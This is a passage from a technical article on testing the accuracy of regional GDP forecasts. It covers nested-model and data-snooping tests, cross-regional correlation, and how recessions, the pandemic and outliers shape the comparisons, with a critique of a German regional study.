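The choice of test can decide the result. Shin and Schor compare professional forecasters' nowcasts of US output growth with a no-change forecast over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. The Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold statistic is 2.76, which is clearly significant, but the statistic based on slow cycles is 1.98, which is not. The professionals probably were better, since both kinds of test easily reject equal accuracy over the 120 quarters from 1987 to 2016, but 40 quarters were too few to establish this with a reliable test.

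No threshold helps, though, if the loss differences are very persistent. Coroneo and Iacone show that this can easily happen with a naive benchmark. For example, if a region's growth slows permanently, a benchmark equal to average past growth will be too high year after year. The persistence makes the average loss difference so uncertain that it can be harder to show that a good forecast beats a poor benchmark than that it beats a decent one. If the persistence is strong enough, the test cannot distinguish equal from unequal accuracy and often rejects equal accuracy when it is true.

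They found the milder form of the problem in forecasts of euro-area inflation. At short horizons, an autoregression was more accurate than either a constant forecast of 2% or a rolling average, but the test did not reject equal accuracy. Plotting the loss differences over time is a quick first check. If they stay on one side of their average for years, the t-statistic is unreliable.

### When one model contains the other

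A factor model that includes past growth nests the autoregression, because it becomes the autoregression when the factors' coefficients are set to zero. If the factors are useless, estimating those coefficients only adds noise to the forecast. Three useless factors raise the expected relative RMSFE to 1.07 with 28 quarters and one lag of growth, according to the error formula given at the start.

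A relative RMSFE of exactly 1.00 would then be mild evidence that the factors do contain information. In 2007 Todd Clark and Kenneth West proposed an adjustment for this, which replaces the loss difference with

$$f_t = e_{0,t}^2 - \left[e_{1,t}^2 - \left(\hat y_{0,t} - \hat y_{1,t}\right)^2\right]$$

where $\hat y_{0,t}$ is the benchmark's forecast and $\hat y_{1,t}$ the larger model's. If the factors are useless, the gap between the two forecasts consists entirely of estimation noise, so subtracting its square removes the larger model's handicap. The test then asks whether the average of $f_t$ is significantly above zero, usually with a one-sided threshold of about 1.65.

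Suppose both models have a mean squared error of 1.00 and their forecasts typically differ by 0.4 points. The average loss difference is zero, but the average of $f_t$ is $0.4^2 = 0.16$. In a long enough test, the Clark-West statistic would be significant even though the factor model was no more accurate.

The adjusted and ordinary tests can give different results because the adjusted test evaluates the predictors and the ordinary one evaluates the forecasts. The adjustment suits a researcher who wants to know whether business surveys contain any information about a region's GDP, but not a finance ministry that has to forecast from 28 quarters of data, since estimation noise will make the ministry's forecasts worse whatever a longer sample might have shown. Coroneo and Iacone note that the ordinary test remains valid for comparing forecasting methods when estimation noise doesn't disappear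 as the sample grows. The noise persists with a rolling window of fixed length but not with an expanding window.

A model that pools regions can forecast more accurately than separate regional models even if the regions' true coefficients differ. *Inference for Forecasting Accuracy* (2025) therefore compares the errors of pooled and separate forecasts instead of testing whether the coefficients are equal.

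### The best of many models

The discussion so far has covered one model and one benchmark, but Lehmann and Wohlrabe had up to 4,862 models per region. Testing that many models raises the problem of data snooping. If all of them were exactly as accurate as the autoregression, about 243 would still appear significantly better, on average, in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

The measured gain of the best model can be large too. If 100 models are no better than the benchmark, each has 32 forecasts, and their loss differences have the same standard deviation of 1, the best model will typically have a relative RMSFE of about 0.75 when the loss differences are unrelated. In practice they are related, because they all contain the benchmark's errors. With a correlation of 0.5, the best model would have a relative RMSFE of about 0.83, which still looks like a very good result.

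Peter Hansen's test of superior predictive ability (SPA), published in 2005, takes the search into account. Its null hypothesis is that none of the $K$ competitors is better than the benchmark:

$$H_0:\; E(d_{k,t}) \le 0 \quad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, K$$

The test statistic is the largest of the competitors' t-statistics, or zero if all of them are negative. To find out how large it could get by luck, the researcher uses a bootstrap:

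1. Draw blocks of consecutive quarters at random from the test period, and join them until the artificial sample is as long as the real one. Use the same quarters for every model.
2. Adjust the averages so that no competitor is truly better than the benchmark.
3. Record the largest t-statistic.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The p-value is the share of artificial samples whose largest t-statistic exceeds the real one.

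Using the same quarters for every model preserves the correlations between the models, so a thousand near-copies of one model don't count as a thousand independent attempts. Hansen's version also limits the influence of very poor models, which could keep Halbert White's earlier "reality check" from detecting a good one.

A model confidence set needs no benchmark model. The researcher starts with all the models and tests whether they are equally accurate. If the test rejects equal accuracy, the researcher drops the model with the worst record and tests the rest again, stopping when the test no longer rejects. With a confidence level of 90%, the remaining set should contain the best model in at least 90% of applications.

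The surviving models are those that the test could not rule out, so they may not be good. A test with few forecasts will often leave many of them. If 60 of 100 models survive, the researcher has learned very little about which is best.

### What the tests add to the German results

Lehmann and Wohlrabe deserve credit for using both procedures, since many studies with far fewer forecasts than models use neither. But their results are less conclusive than they appear.

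In all 12 of their lists, the top model has an SPA p-value of 1.000. They used each model as the benchmark in turn, and when the most accurate one is the benchmark, every competitor has a negative average loss difference. The statistic is then zero and the p-value is 1, however small the top model's lead, so this p-value isn't overwhelming support for that model.

The p-values of the other models contain more information, although they don't follow the ranking. Here are three entries from the list for Saxony one quarter ahead:

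| Model | Relative RMSFE | SPA p-value | In confidence set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted combination | 0.582 | 1.000 | yes |
| Two indicators: construction orders on hand and consumer climate | 0.737 | 0.448 | yes |
| Trimmed average | 0.740 | 0.000 | no |

The trimmed average and the two-indicator model are equally accurate for practical purposes, yet the test rejects only the trimmed average. This is probably because the trimmed average and the weighted combination average many of the same forecasts. Their errors should be highly correlated, so the gap between them varies little and is easy to detect. The two-indicator model makes different errors, so a gap of the same size could more easily be due to chance. Its place in the confidence set is therefore not evidence that it is better than the trimmed average.

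The same effect could explain why only one of two other models in this list is in the confidence set, even though they have the same relative RMSFE, 0.758, and similar p-values, 0.330 and 0.317. Each combines construction orders on hand with a consumer survey series. When two models are nearly identical, a trivial difference between them can be consistent enough to be statistically significant.

Lehmann and Wohlrabe also write that the autoregression is "significantly outperformed" for all three regions and all horizons. Their tables give p-values only for the 20 best models, which never include the autoregression. The claim is plausible, because the tests reject many models that had smaller errors than the autoregression. But those rejections probably depend on the weighted combination, which is the strongest competitor in nearly every list. If its weights used errors that were not yet known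 when the forecasts were made, the p-values of all the models ranked below it are too low, and no significance test can correct for that.

Computing the confidence sets takes a lot of processing, so Lehmann and Wohlrabe included only the 250 models with the lowest RMSFE and excluded the other 95% or so without testing them. They selected the 250 on the same 32 forecasts that the procedure then used, so a factor model that was truly the best might have been left out because of two or three unlucky quarters. The confidence level applies at most to the choice among the 250.

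Then there is the bootstrap. Lehmann and Wohlrabe used blocks of 12 quarters, so each artificial sample of 32 quarters consists of fewer than three full blocks. They drew 2,500 samples, but more draws cannot make up for the shortage of separate blocks. Long blocks also make the results look too certain. For independent loss differences, the bootstrap variance of the average is too small by a factor of about

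$$1 - \frac{12}{32} = 0.625$$

The artificial averages therefore vary about a fifth less than they should. For a single comparison at the 5% level, this alone would raise the rate of false rejections to about 10%. Blocks have to be long enough to preserve the overlap between forecasts, but five or six quarters would have been enough here.

Four quarters ahead, the confidence set for Saxony contains only the weighted combination. The small sets at this horizon mean that the procedure could separate the models easily, not, as Lehmann and Wohlrabe suggest, that regional GDP is harder to predict far ahead. Such easy separation is surprising for 32 overlapping forecasts and adds to the earlier doubts about the combination's weights.

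It would be simpler and more convincing to choose one combination in advance, such as the equally weighted average, and compare it with the autoregression using a fixed-smoothing test. The result would not need correcting for a search or depend on questionable weights. The best-placed factor model, with a relative RMSFE of 0.909 for Saxony four quarters ahead, would probably fail such a test. It was the best of 72, and under the assumptions of the invented example, its t-statistic would be about 1.0 even without overlap.

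### More regions, same shocks

A forecaster with 50 regions and 32 quarters has 1,600 forecasts, which sounds like plenty. If the regions' loss differences were independent, it would be. But if any two regions have a correlation of $\rho$ in the same period, the earlier formula for averaging forecasts applies to regions too, and the variance of the average over $n$ regions and $T$ periods is

$$\text{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{s^2}{T}\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

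More regions shrink only the second term. This is what 50 regions would add to the invented example, in which the model cuts the typical error by 10%:

| Correlation between regions | Equivalent number of independent regions | t-statistic | Relative RMSFE needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 7.6 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 3.1 | 0.94 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.86 |

Even with a correlation of only 0.1 between regions, 50 regions provide less information than nine independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much as two, and 1,000 regions would provide hardly any more. Having the equivalent of two independent regions instead of one still lowers the gain needed for significance from 20% to 14%.

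Ignoring the correlation can make equally accurate forecasts appear to differ in accuracy. In *Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data*, Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues (2020) simulated forecasts that were equally accurate on average but whose loss differences had common shocks. With ten units (such as countries or regions) and ten periods, a test that assumed independent units rejected equal accuracy 48% of the time instead of 5%. With 100 units, it did so 80% of the time, because it treated the same shock in each additional unit as new evidence. A test that allowed for the correlation rejected equal accuracy 8% of the time with 100 units and ten periods, and about 5% of the time with 30 periods.

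A simple remedy is to average the loss differences across all units in each period and run the Diebold-Mariano test on those averages, as Qu, Timmermann and Zhu (2023) do in *Comparing Forecasting Performance with Panel Data*. The averages already reflect any correlation between units, so the researcher doesn't need to model it. In Fosten and Greenaway-McGrevy's test on the US states, for example, this would reduce 1,250 forecasts to 25 quarterly averages. The test's sample size is the number of quarters, so the small-sample problems described above remain.

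Qu and colleagues also describe a test that can work with as few as two blocks of time if there are many units. It requires each block's average to be roughly normal and independent of the others. National shocks make these conditions hard to meet in regional data.

A difference between methods can remain significant after errors are averaged within periods. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, compared sales forecasts for the online marketplace where they work. With 126 errors for the total market, no method was significantly better than the one the company used. With 66,068 errors for individual customers, 19 of 24 methods were significantly better. The larger sample doesn't fully explain this contrast, because the company's method really was worse at forecasting individual customers. When they averaged the differences within each month,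 which left 25 averages, all 19 methods were still significantly better. Large differences can remain significant after this averaging, but a 5% or 10% gain in a regional test may not.

It is hard to show that one competent forecaster of national GDP is more accurate than another. Akgun and colleagues compared the next-year growth forecasts of the OECD and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for 29 countries from 1998 to 2016. When they tested each country separately, only five showed a difference at the 10% level for either squared or absolute errors, and about three would do so by chance on each measure. A panel test of all the countries together found no overall difference either. Qu and colleagues used 30 years of data for a large group of countries, and in most comparisons they could not reject equal accuracy between the IMF's growth forecasts and those of private forecasters.

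An overall test can also miss differences that cancel out. Two models might be equally accurate on average even though one is better in small regions and worse in large ones. The joint model for the US states, for example, was worse in California and Texas. Akgun and colleagues therefore also tested whether two forecasters were equally accurate within each of several groups. They found no significant difference between the forecasters when they split the countries into the G7 and the other 22.

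An algorithm then sorted the countries into two groups by their loss differences, and this time every test rejected equal accuracy. But the algorithm formed the groups so that their loss differences would differ, so finding a difference in the same data proves little. This is data snooping again, across groups of countries instead of models. A regional study can avoid it by fixing the groups beforehand, for instance by each region's share of manufacturing.

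## How much do recessions and the pandemic decide the results?

Even with 32 forecasts, a single quarter can decide a comparison. Suppose an autoregression misses growth by 1 percentage point in 31 quarters and by 5 points in a crash. A factor model makes the same errors, except that it misses the crash by 3 points. The squared errors add up to 56 for the autoregression and 40 for the factor model, so the relative RMSFE is √(40/56) = 0.85, a 15% gain that comes entirely from the crash quarter.

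The model could even have been less accurate than the benchmark in every ordinary quarter. If its errors in those quarters were 1.1 points, its relative RMSFE would still be 0.91, but the ratio of mean absolute errors would be 1.03, so the ranking would depend on which score is used.

The Diebold-Mariano test offers some protection against a single quarter deciding the result. If two models differ in only one quarter, the basic t-statistic is exactly 1, however large the difference, because that quarter raises the average and its standard error in the same proportion. But recessions usually last longer than a quarter. With 32 forecasts, if one model is better by the same amount in four quarters and there is no difference in the rest, the t-statistic is 2.1, just above the 5% threshold. The basic test treats the four quarters as independent even if they all belong to one recession.

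### Tests that include 2009 or 2020

In Lehmann and Wohlrabe's German tests, the autoregression's typical error for Baden-Württemberg one quarter ahead was about 1.7 points. A 6-point miss in one quarter of the 2009 crash would account for 39% of its total squared error. The crash affects scores far more for hard-hit states such as North Rhine-Westphalia than for Berlin. In the European test, two of the six nowcasts for each region are for the pandemic years 2020 and 2021.

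The pandemic can outweigh everything else. Babii, Barbaglia and colleagues (2025), in *Nowcasting and aggregation*, nowcast euro-area GDP growth with MIDAS regressions. One model used only data for the euro area as a whole. Others nowcast each of the 19 member countries and took a weighted average, using either a separate regression for each country or a pooled panel. These are the results for nowcasts made at the end of the quarter:

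| Model | 2016–2022 | 2016–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Euro-area data only, RMSFE (percentage points) | 3.37 | 0.18 |
| Pooled panel, relative RMSFE | 0.66 | 2.17 |
| Separate country regressions, relative RMSFE | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Combination of three models, relative RMSFE | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The pooled panel had the smallest error over the full period, but before the pandemic its error was more than twice that of the model with only euro-area data. The full-period score almost entirely reflects accuracy during the pandemic and its aftermath. The 16 quarters before 2020 are 57% of the forecasts but contribute less than 0.2% of the euro-area model's total squared error. If the panel had made no errors in those quarters, its relative RMSFE for the full period would have improved only from 0.663 to 0.657.

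The combination did well in both periods, but partly with the benefit of hindsight, because Babii and colleagues considered where each model had performed best when they chose the three to combine. They report similar results for other choices of models.

Including the pandemic in the test period doesn't always reverse the ranking of models. In *Nowcasting in a Pandemic using Non-Parametric Mixed Frequency VARs* (2020), a VAR built from regression trees, which can capture abrupt changes, produced better nowcasts than a linear one up to 2019, and its lead tended to grow once the test included the pandemic.

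### Scoring recessions and expansions separately

Scoring forecasts separately for recessions and expansions shows where a gain in accuracy comes from. *Assessing Nowcast Accuracy of US GDP Growth in Real Time* (Siliverstovs, 2017) estimates US GDP growth in 107 quarters from 1985 to 2011, using the data available at the time. Only 14 of these quarters were in recessions. The table gives the RMSFEs of single-indicator models relative to an autoregression, for estimates made about a week after the quarter ended.

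| Indicator | All quarters | Expansions | Recessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New orders (survey) | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Manufacturing survey index | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Employment | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Housing starts | 1.01 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

The recession quarters are 13% of the sample but account for 42% of the autoregression's squared error and about four fifths of the gain from adding new orders. Employment helped only in recessions. Housing starts were very useful in the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009, but the model that used them badly underestimated growth afterwards, and over the whole period they look useless.

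Siliverstovs and Wochner (2020), in *Recessions as Breadwinner for Forecasters State-Dependent Evaluation of Predictive Ability*, ran a similar comparison for a standard factor model. They added five principal components to an autoregression and forecast 216 US series from 1985 to 2018. This is the share of series for which the factor model beat the autoregression:

| Horizon | All quarters | Expansions | Recessions |
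|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 49.5% | 38.9% | 62.0% |
| 2 quarters | 45.8% | 25.0% | 63.0% |
| 4 quarters | 47.7% | 24.5% | 69.4% |

At the four-quarter horizon, the median relative RMSFE was 1.07 in expansions and 0.91 in recessions. An overall figure close to 1 therefore doesn't show that the model was usually less accurate than the benchmark in expansions and more accurate in recessions.

Part of the pattern follows from the arithmetic of regression. Suppose growth responds to a factor $F$ with a coefficient $\beta$, and the estimate of $\beta$ has an error variance of $v$. Including the factor then lowers the expected squared error by

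$$(\beta^2 - v)\,F^2$$

With $\beta = 0.5$ and $v = 0.05$, the gain is 0.05 when the factor is half a standard deviation from its mean and 3.2 when it is four standard deviations away. A single quarter of deep recession therefore adds as much to the total gain as 64 quiet quarters. This explains why gains are small in expansions, but it doesn't explain losses. The losses may come from useless factors, which add noise in every quarter, or from coefficients that reflect past recessions and are too large for ordinary times.

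Factor models don't always do best in recessions. In *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels* (2026), a factor model's forecasts of US GDP were about 7% more accurate than its benchmark's in normal times since 2000, but 16% less accurate in 2008–09 and 12% less accurate in 2020–21. For consumer prices it was the other way round.

Siliverstovs also found that averages of one-indicator models severely underestimated the depth of the Great Recession, while a single model with all 12 indicators could capture it once enough monthly data were available. This fits the earlier example with interest rates and orders, where averaged forecasts responded weakly, but it fits less well with the German results, where averages did best over years that included 2009.

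Scores for recessions alone can mislead because the researcher picks the quarters by their outcome. A forecaster who predicts a 1% fall every quarter will score well in recessions, even though the forecasts are useless. Splitting the sample by something known when the forecast was made is safer. *Regime-Dependent Nowcasting of the Austrian Economy* (Hlouskova and Fortin, 2026) separates good times from bad using surveys available by the end of the month. *State-Dependent Forecasting of Economic Activity* (Kotchoni and Stevanovic, 2025) conditions its forecasts on the estimated probability of a recession. Either approach would suit regions, which rarely have official recession dates.

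### How one quarter distorts the factors

Extreme quarters affect a model's estimates as well as its forecast score. Two indicators might be unrelated over 27 ordinary quarters, each with a standard deviation of 1, and then both fall by 10 in the 28th. Their correlation over all 28 quarters would be 0.78, and principal components would treat them as closely related.

An extreme quarter can also hide a real relationship. In Ecuador's recession of 2015–16, credit, deposits and sales all weakened together. In 2020, as Bajaña-Villagómez and colleagues describe, sales fell by nearly 40% at the worst point, but credit kept growing, partly because banks let customers postpone repayments. If credit and sales have a correlation of 0.6 over 27 ordinary quarters, adding one quarter in which sales fall by 10 standard deviations and credit rises by 1 lowers the correlation to 0.11. Credit would then lose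 much of its loading, although its relationship with sales in ordinary quarters had not changed.

### Dropping, down-weighting or fat tails

The simplest remedy is to drop the extreme quarters when estimating the model, which restores the correlation in the example to 0.6. The nowcast still has to use data from those quarters, because a forecaster who discarded the data for April 2020 would have predicted a fairly normal second quarter.

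Siliverstovs and Wochner handled outliers with a mechanical rule from earlier work by Stock and Watson. They replaced any value more than six interquartile ranges from its series' median. The interquartile range is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and for normally distributed data the threshold is about eight standard deviations. The rule changed less than 0.25% of their observations. They also applied it to the series they were forecasting, so the forecasts were not scored against some of the most extreme outcomes.

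*Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (2024) leaves March to June 2020 out of its pandemic evaluation, purely for simplicity. The econometric models still made some large errors in the second half of 2020, so excluding the worst months does not fully remove the pandemic's effect on the results.

A second remedy, stochastic volatility, lets the size of the shocks change over time:

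$$\ln\sigma_t^2 = \ln\sigma_{t-1}^2 + \nu_t$$

Here $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the shocks in period $t$, and $\nu_t$ is a random change. The estimation weights each quarter in proportion to $1/\sigma_t^2$. If the estimated standard deviation of the shocks in the pandemic quarter is ten times its usual value, that quarter gets 1% of the normal weight, and the correlation between credit and sales is 0.59. But volatility in this equation is persistent, so one extreme quarter can leave the forecast distributions too wide for years.

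Fat-tailed errors avoid that. The model assumes that the errors follow Student's t distribution, in which extreme values are more common than in the normal distribution. An error of $z$ times the usual size then gets the weight

$$\frac{\nu + 1}{\nu + z^2}$$

where $\nu$ now stands for the degrees of freedom. With $\nu = 5$, an error of normal size has a weight of 1, one three times as large has 0.43, and one ten times as large has 0.06. This works well for isolated outliers, but the model judges every quarter separately and won't expect a turbulent year to stay turbulent.

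The European Central Bank (ECB) now combines these methods. *Short-term forecasting of euro area economic activity in an uncertain world* (Eraslan, Fabbri and Saiz, 2025) describes factor models with stochastic volatility and an adjustment for outliers, and VARs that also have t-distributed errors. The ECB reports the median of the forecast distribution instead of the mean because extreme values affect the median less.

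The old models did better before the pandemic, but from 2022 to mid-2025 the new ones were more accurate, in both mean absolute error and CRPS. That period covers only 14 quarters, and the ECB changed the indicators at the same time, so the gain may not come from the treatment of volatility.

According to Hlouskova and Fortin, Austrian forecasters also modified their factor models for the pandemic, then abandoned the changes because the modified models worked poorly in normal times. It makes sense to test any adjustment on ordinary quarters too. Linzenich and Meunier's (2025) nowcasting toolbox includes an adjustment for pandemic observations, which should make such comparisons easier.

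### Testing for changes in relative accuracy

A plot is a good place to start. Siliverstovs adds up the differences between the benchmark's squared errors and the model's:

$$C_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t}\left(e_{0,s}^2 - e_{1,s}^2\right)$$

A steadily rising line means the model gains a little in most quarters. In the example at the start, the line stays at zero in ordinary quarters and jumps by 16 in the crash. For US growth, Siliverstovs's lines were mostly flat in expansions and jumped in recessions.

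Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi published a formal version, the fluctuation test, in 2010. It computes a Diebold-Mariano statistic over a moving window of $m$ forecasts:

$$F_t = \frac{1}{\hat\sigma\sqrt m}\sum_{j \in \text{window}} d_j$$

where $d_j$ is the loss difference and $\hat\sigma$ its long-run standard deviation over the whole test. If $F_t$ crosses the threshold in any window, the test rejects the hypothesis that the models were equally accurate throughout. The threshold is higher than usual because the test looks at many windows. When the window is half as long as the test, it is about 2.78 at the 5% level.

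That requires a lot of data. Suppose again that the benchmark's RMSFE and the standard deviation of the loss differences are both 1. With 32 forecasts and a window of 16, the relative RMSFE must be 0.55 or less in some window. With 128 forecasts and a window of 64, it must be 0.81 or less, a gain of almost 20% sustained over 16 years.

Moving windows are also poorly suited to recessions, since a 16-quarter window mixes a short recession with many quarters of ordinary growth. *Evaluating Forecast Performance with State Dependence* lets the relative accuracy of forecasts change when an economic variable crosses a threshold, which the test estimates. Fossati developed a test that does not require the researcher to know when the economy changed state.

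Both approaches are limited by the small number of recessions in the sample. If 4 of 32 quarters are in recession, the gap between the average loss difference in recessions and the average in other quarters has a standard error about three times that of the overall average, even if loss differences vary no more in recessions than at other times. In practice they vary far more in recessions, and the four quarters usually come from one event.

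### Should crises count in full?

There is a good case for including crises when scoring forecasts, because a regional finance ministry can tolerate small errors in quiet quarters, but a missed crash can wreck its budget. If the harm from an error grows with the square of its size, reducing one error from 5 points to 3 helps as much as eliminating 1-point errors in 16 ordinary quarters.

A model's accuracy in one crisis is very little evidence of its accuracy in the next, because crises hit different industries. The 2009 recession hit exporters hardest, the pandemic hit travel and hospitality, and the energy crisis of 2022 hit energy-intensive industry. A model that did well in one of them may have had indicators that suited only that crisis, as happened with housing starts in the United States.

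A study should report the score for all quarters, the score without the crisis, and the individual errors in the crisis quarters. The researcher should fix the crisis dates before seeing the errors, to avoid calling a quarter exceptional just because the model missed it. If a model is more accurate both with and without the crisis, the choice is easy. If it is more accurate only when the crisis is included, the ministry has to decide how much accuracy in ordinary years it would give up for the chance of a better warning in the next crisis.
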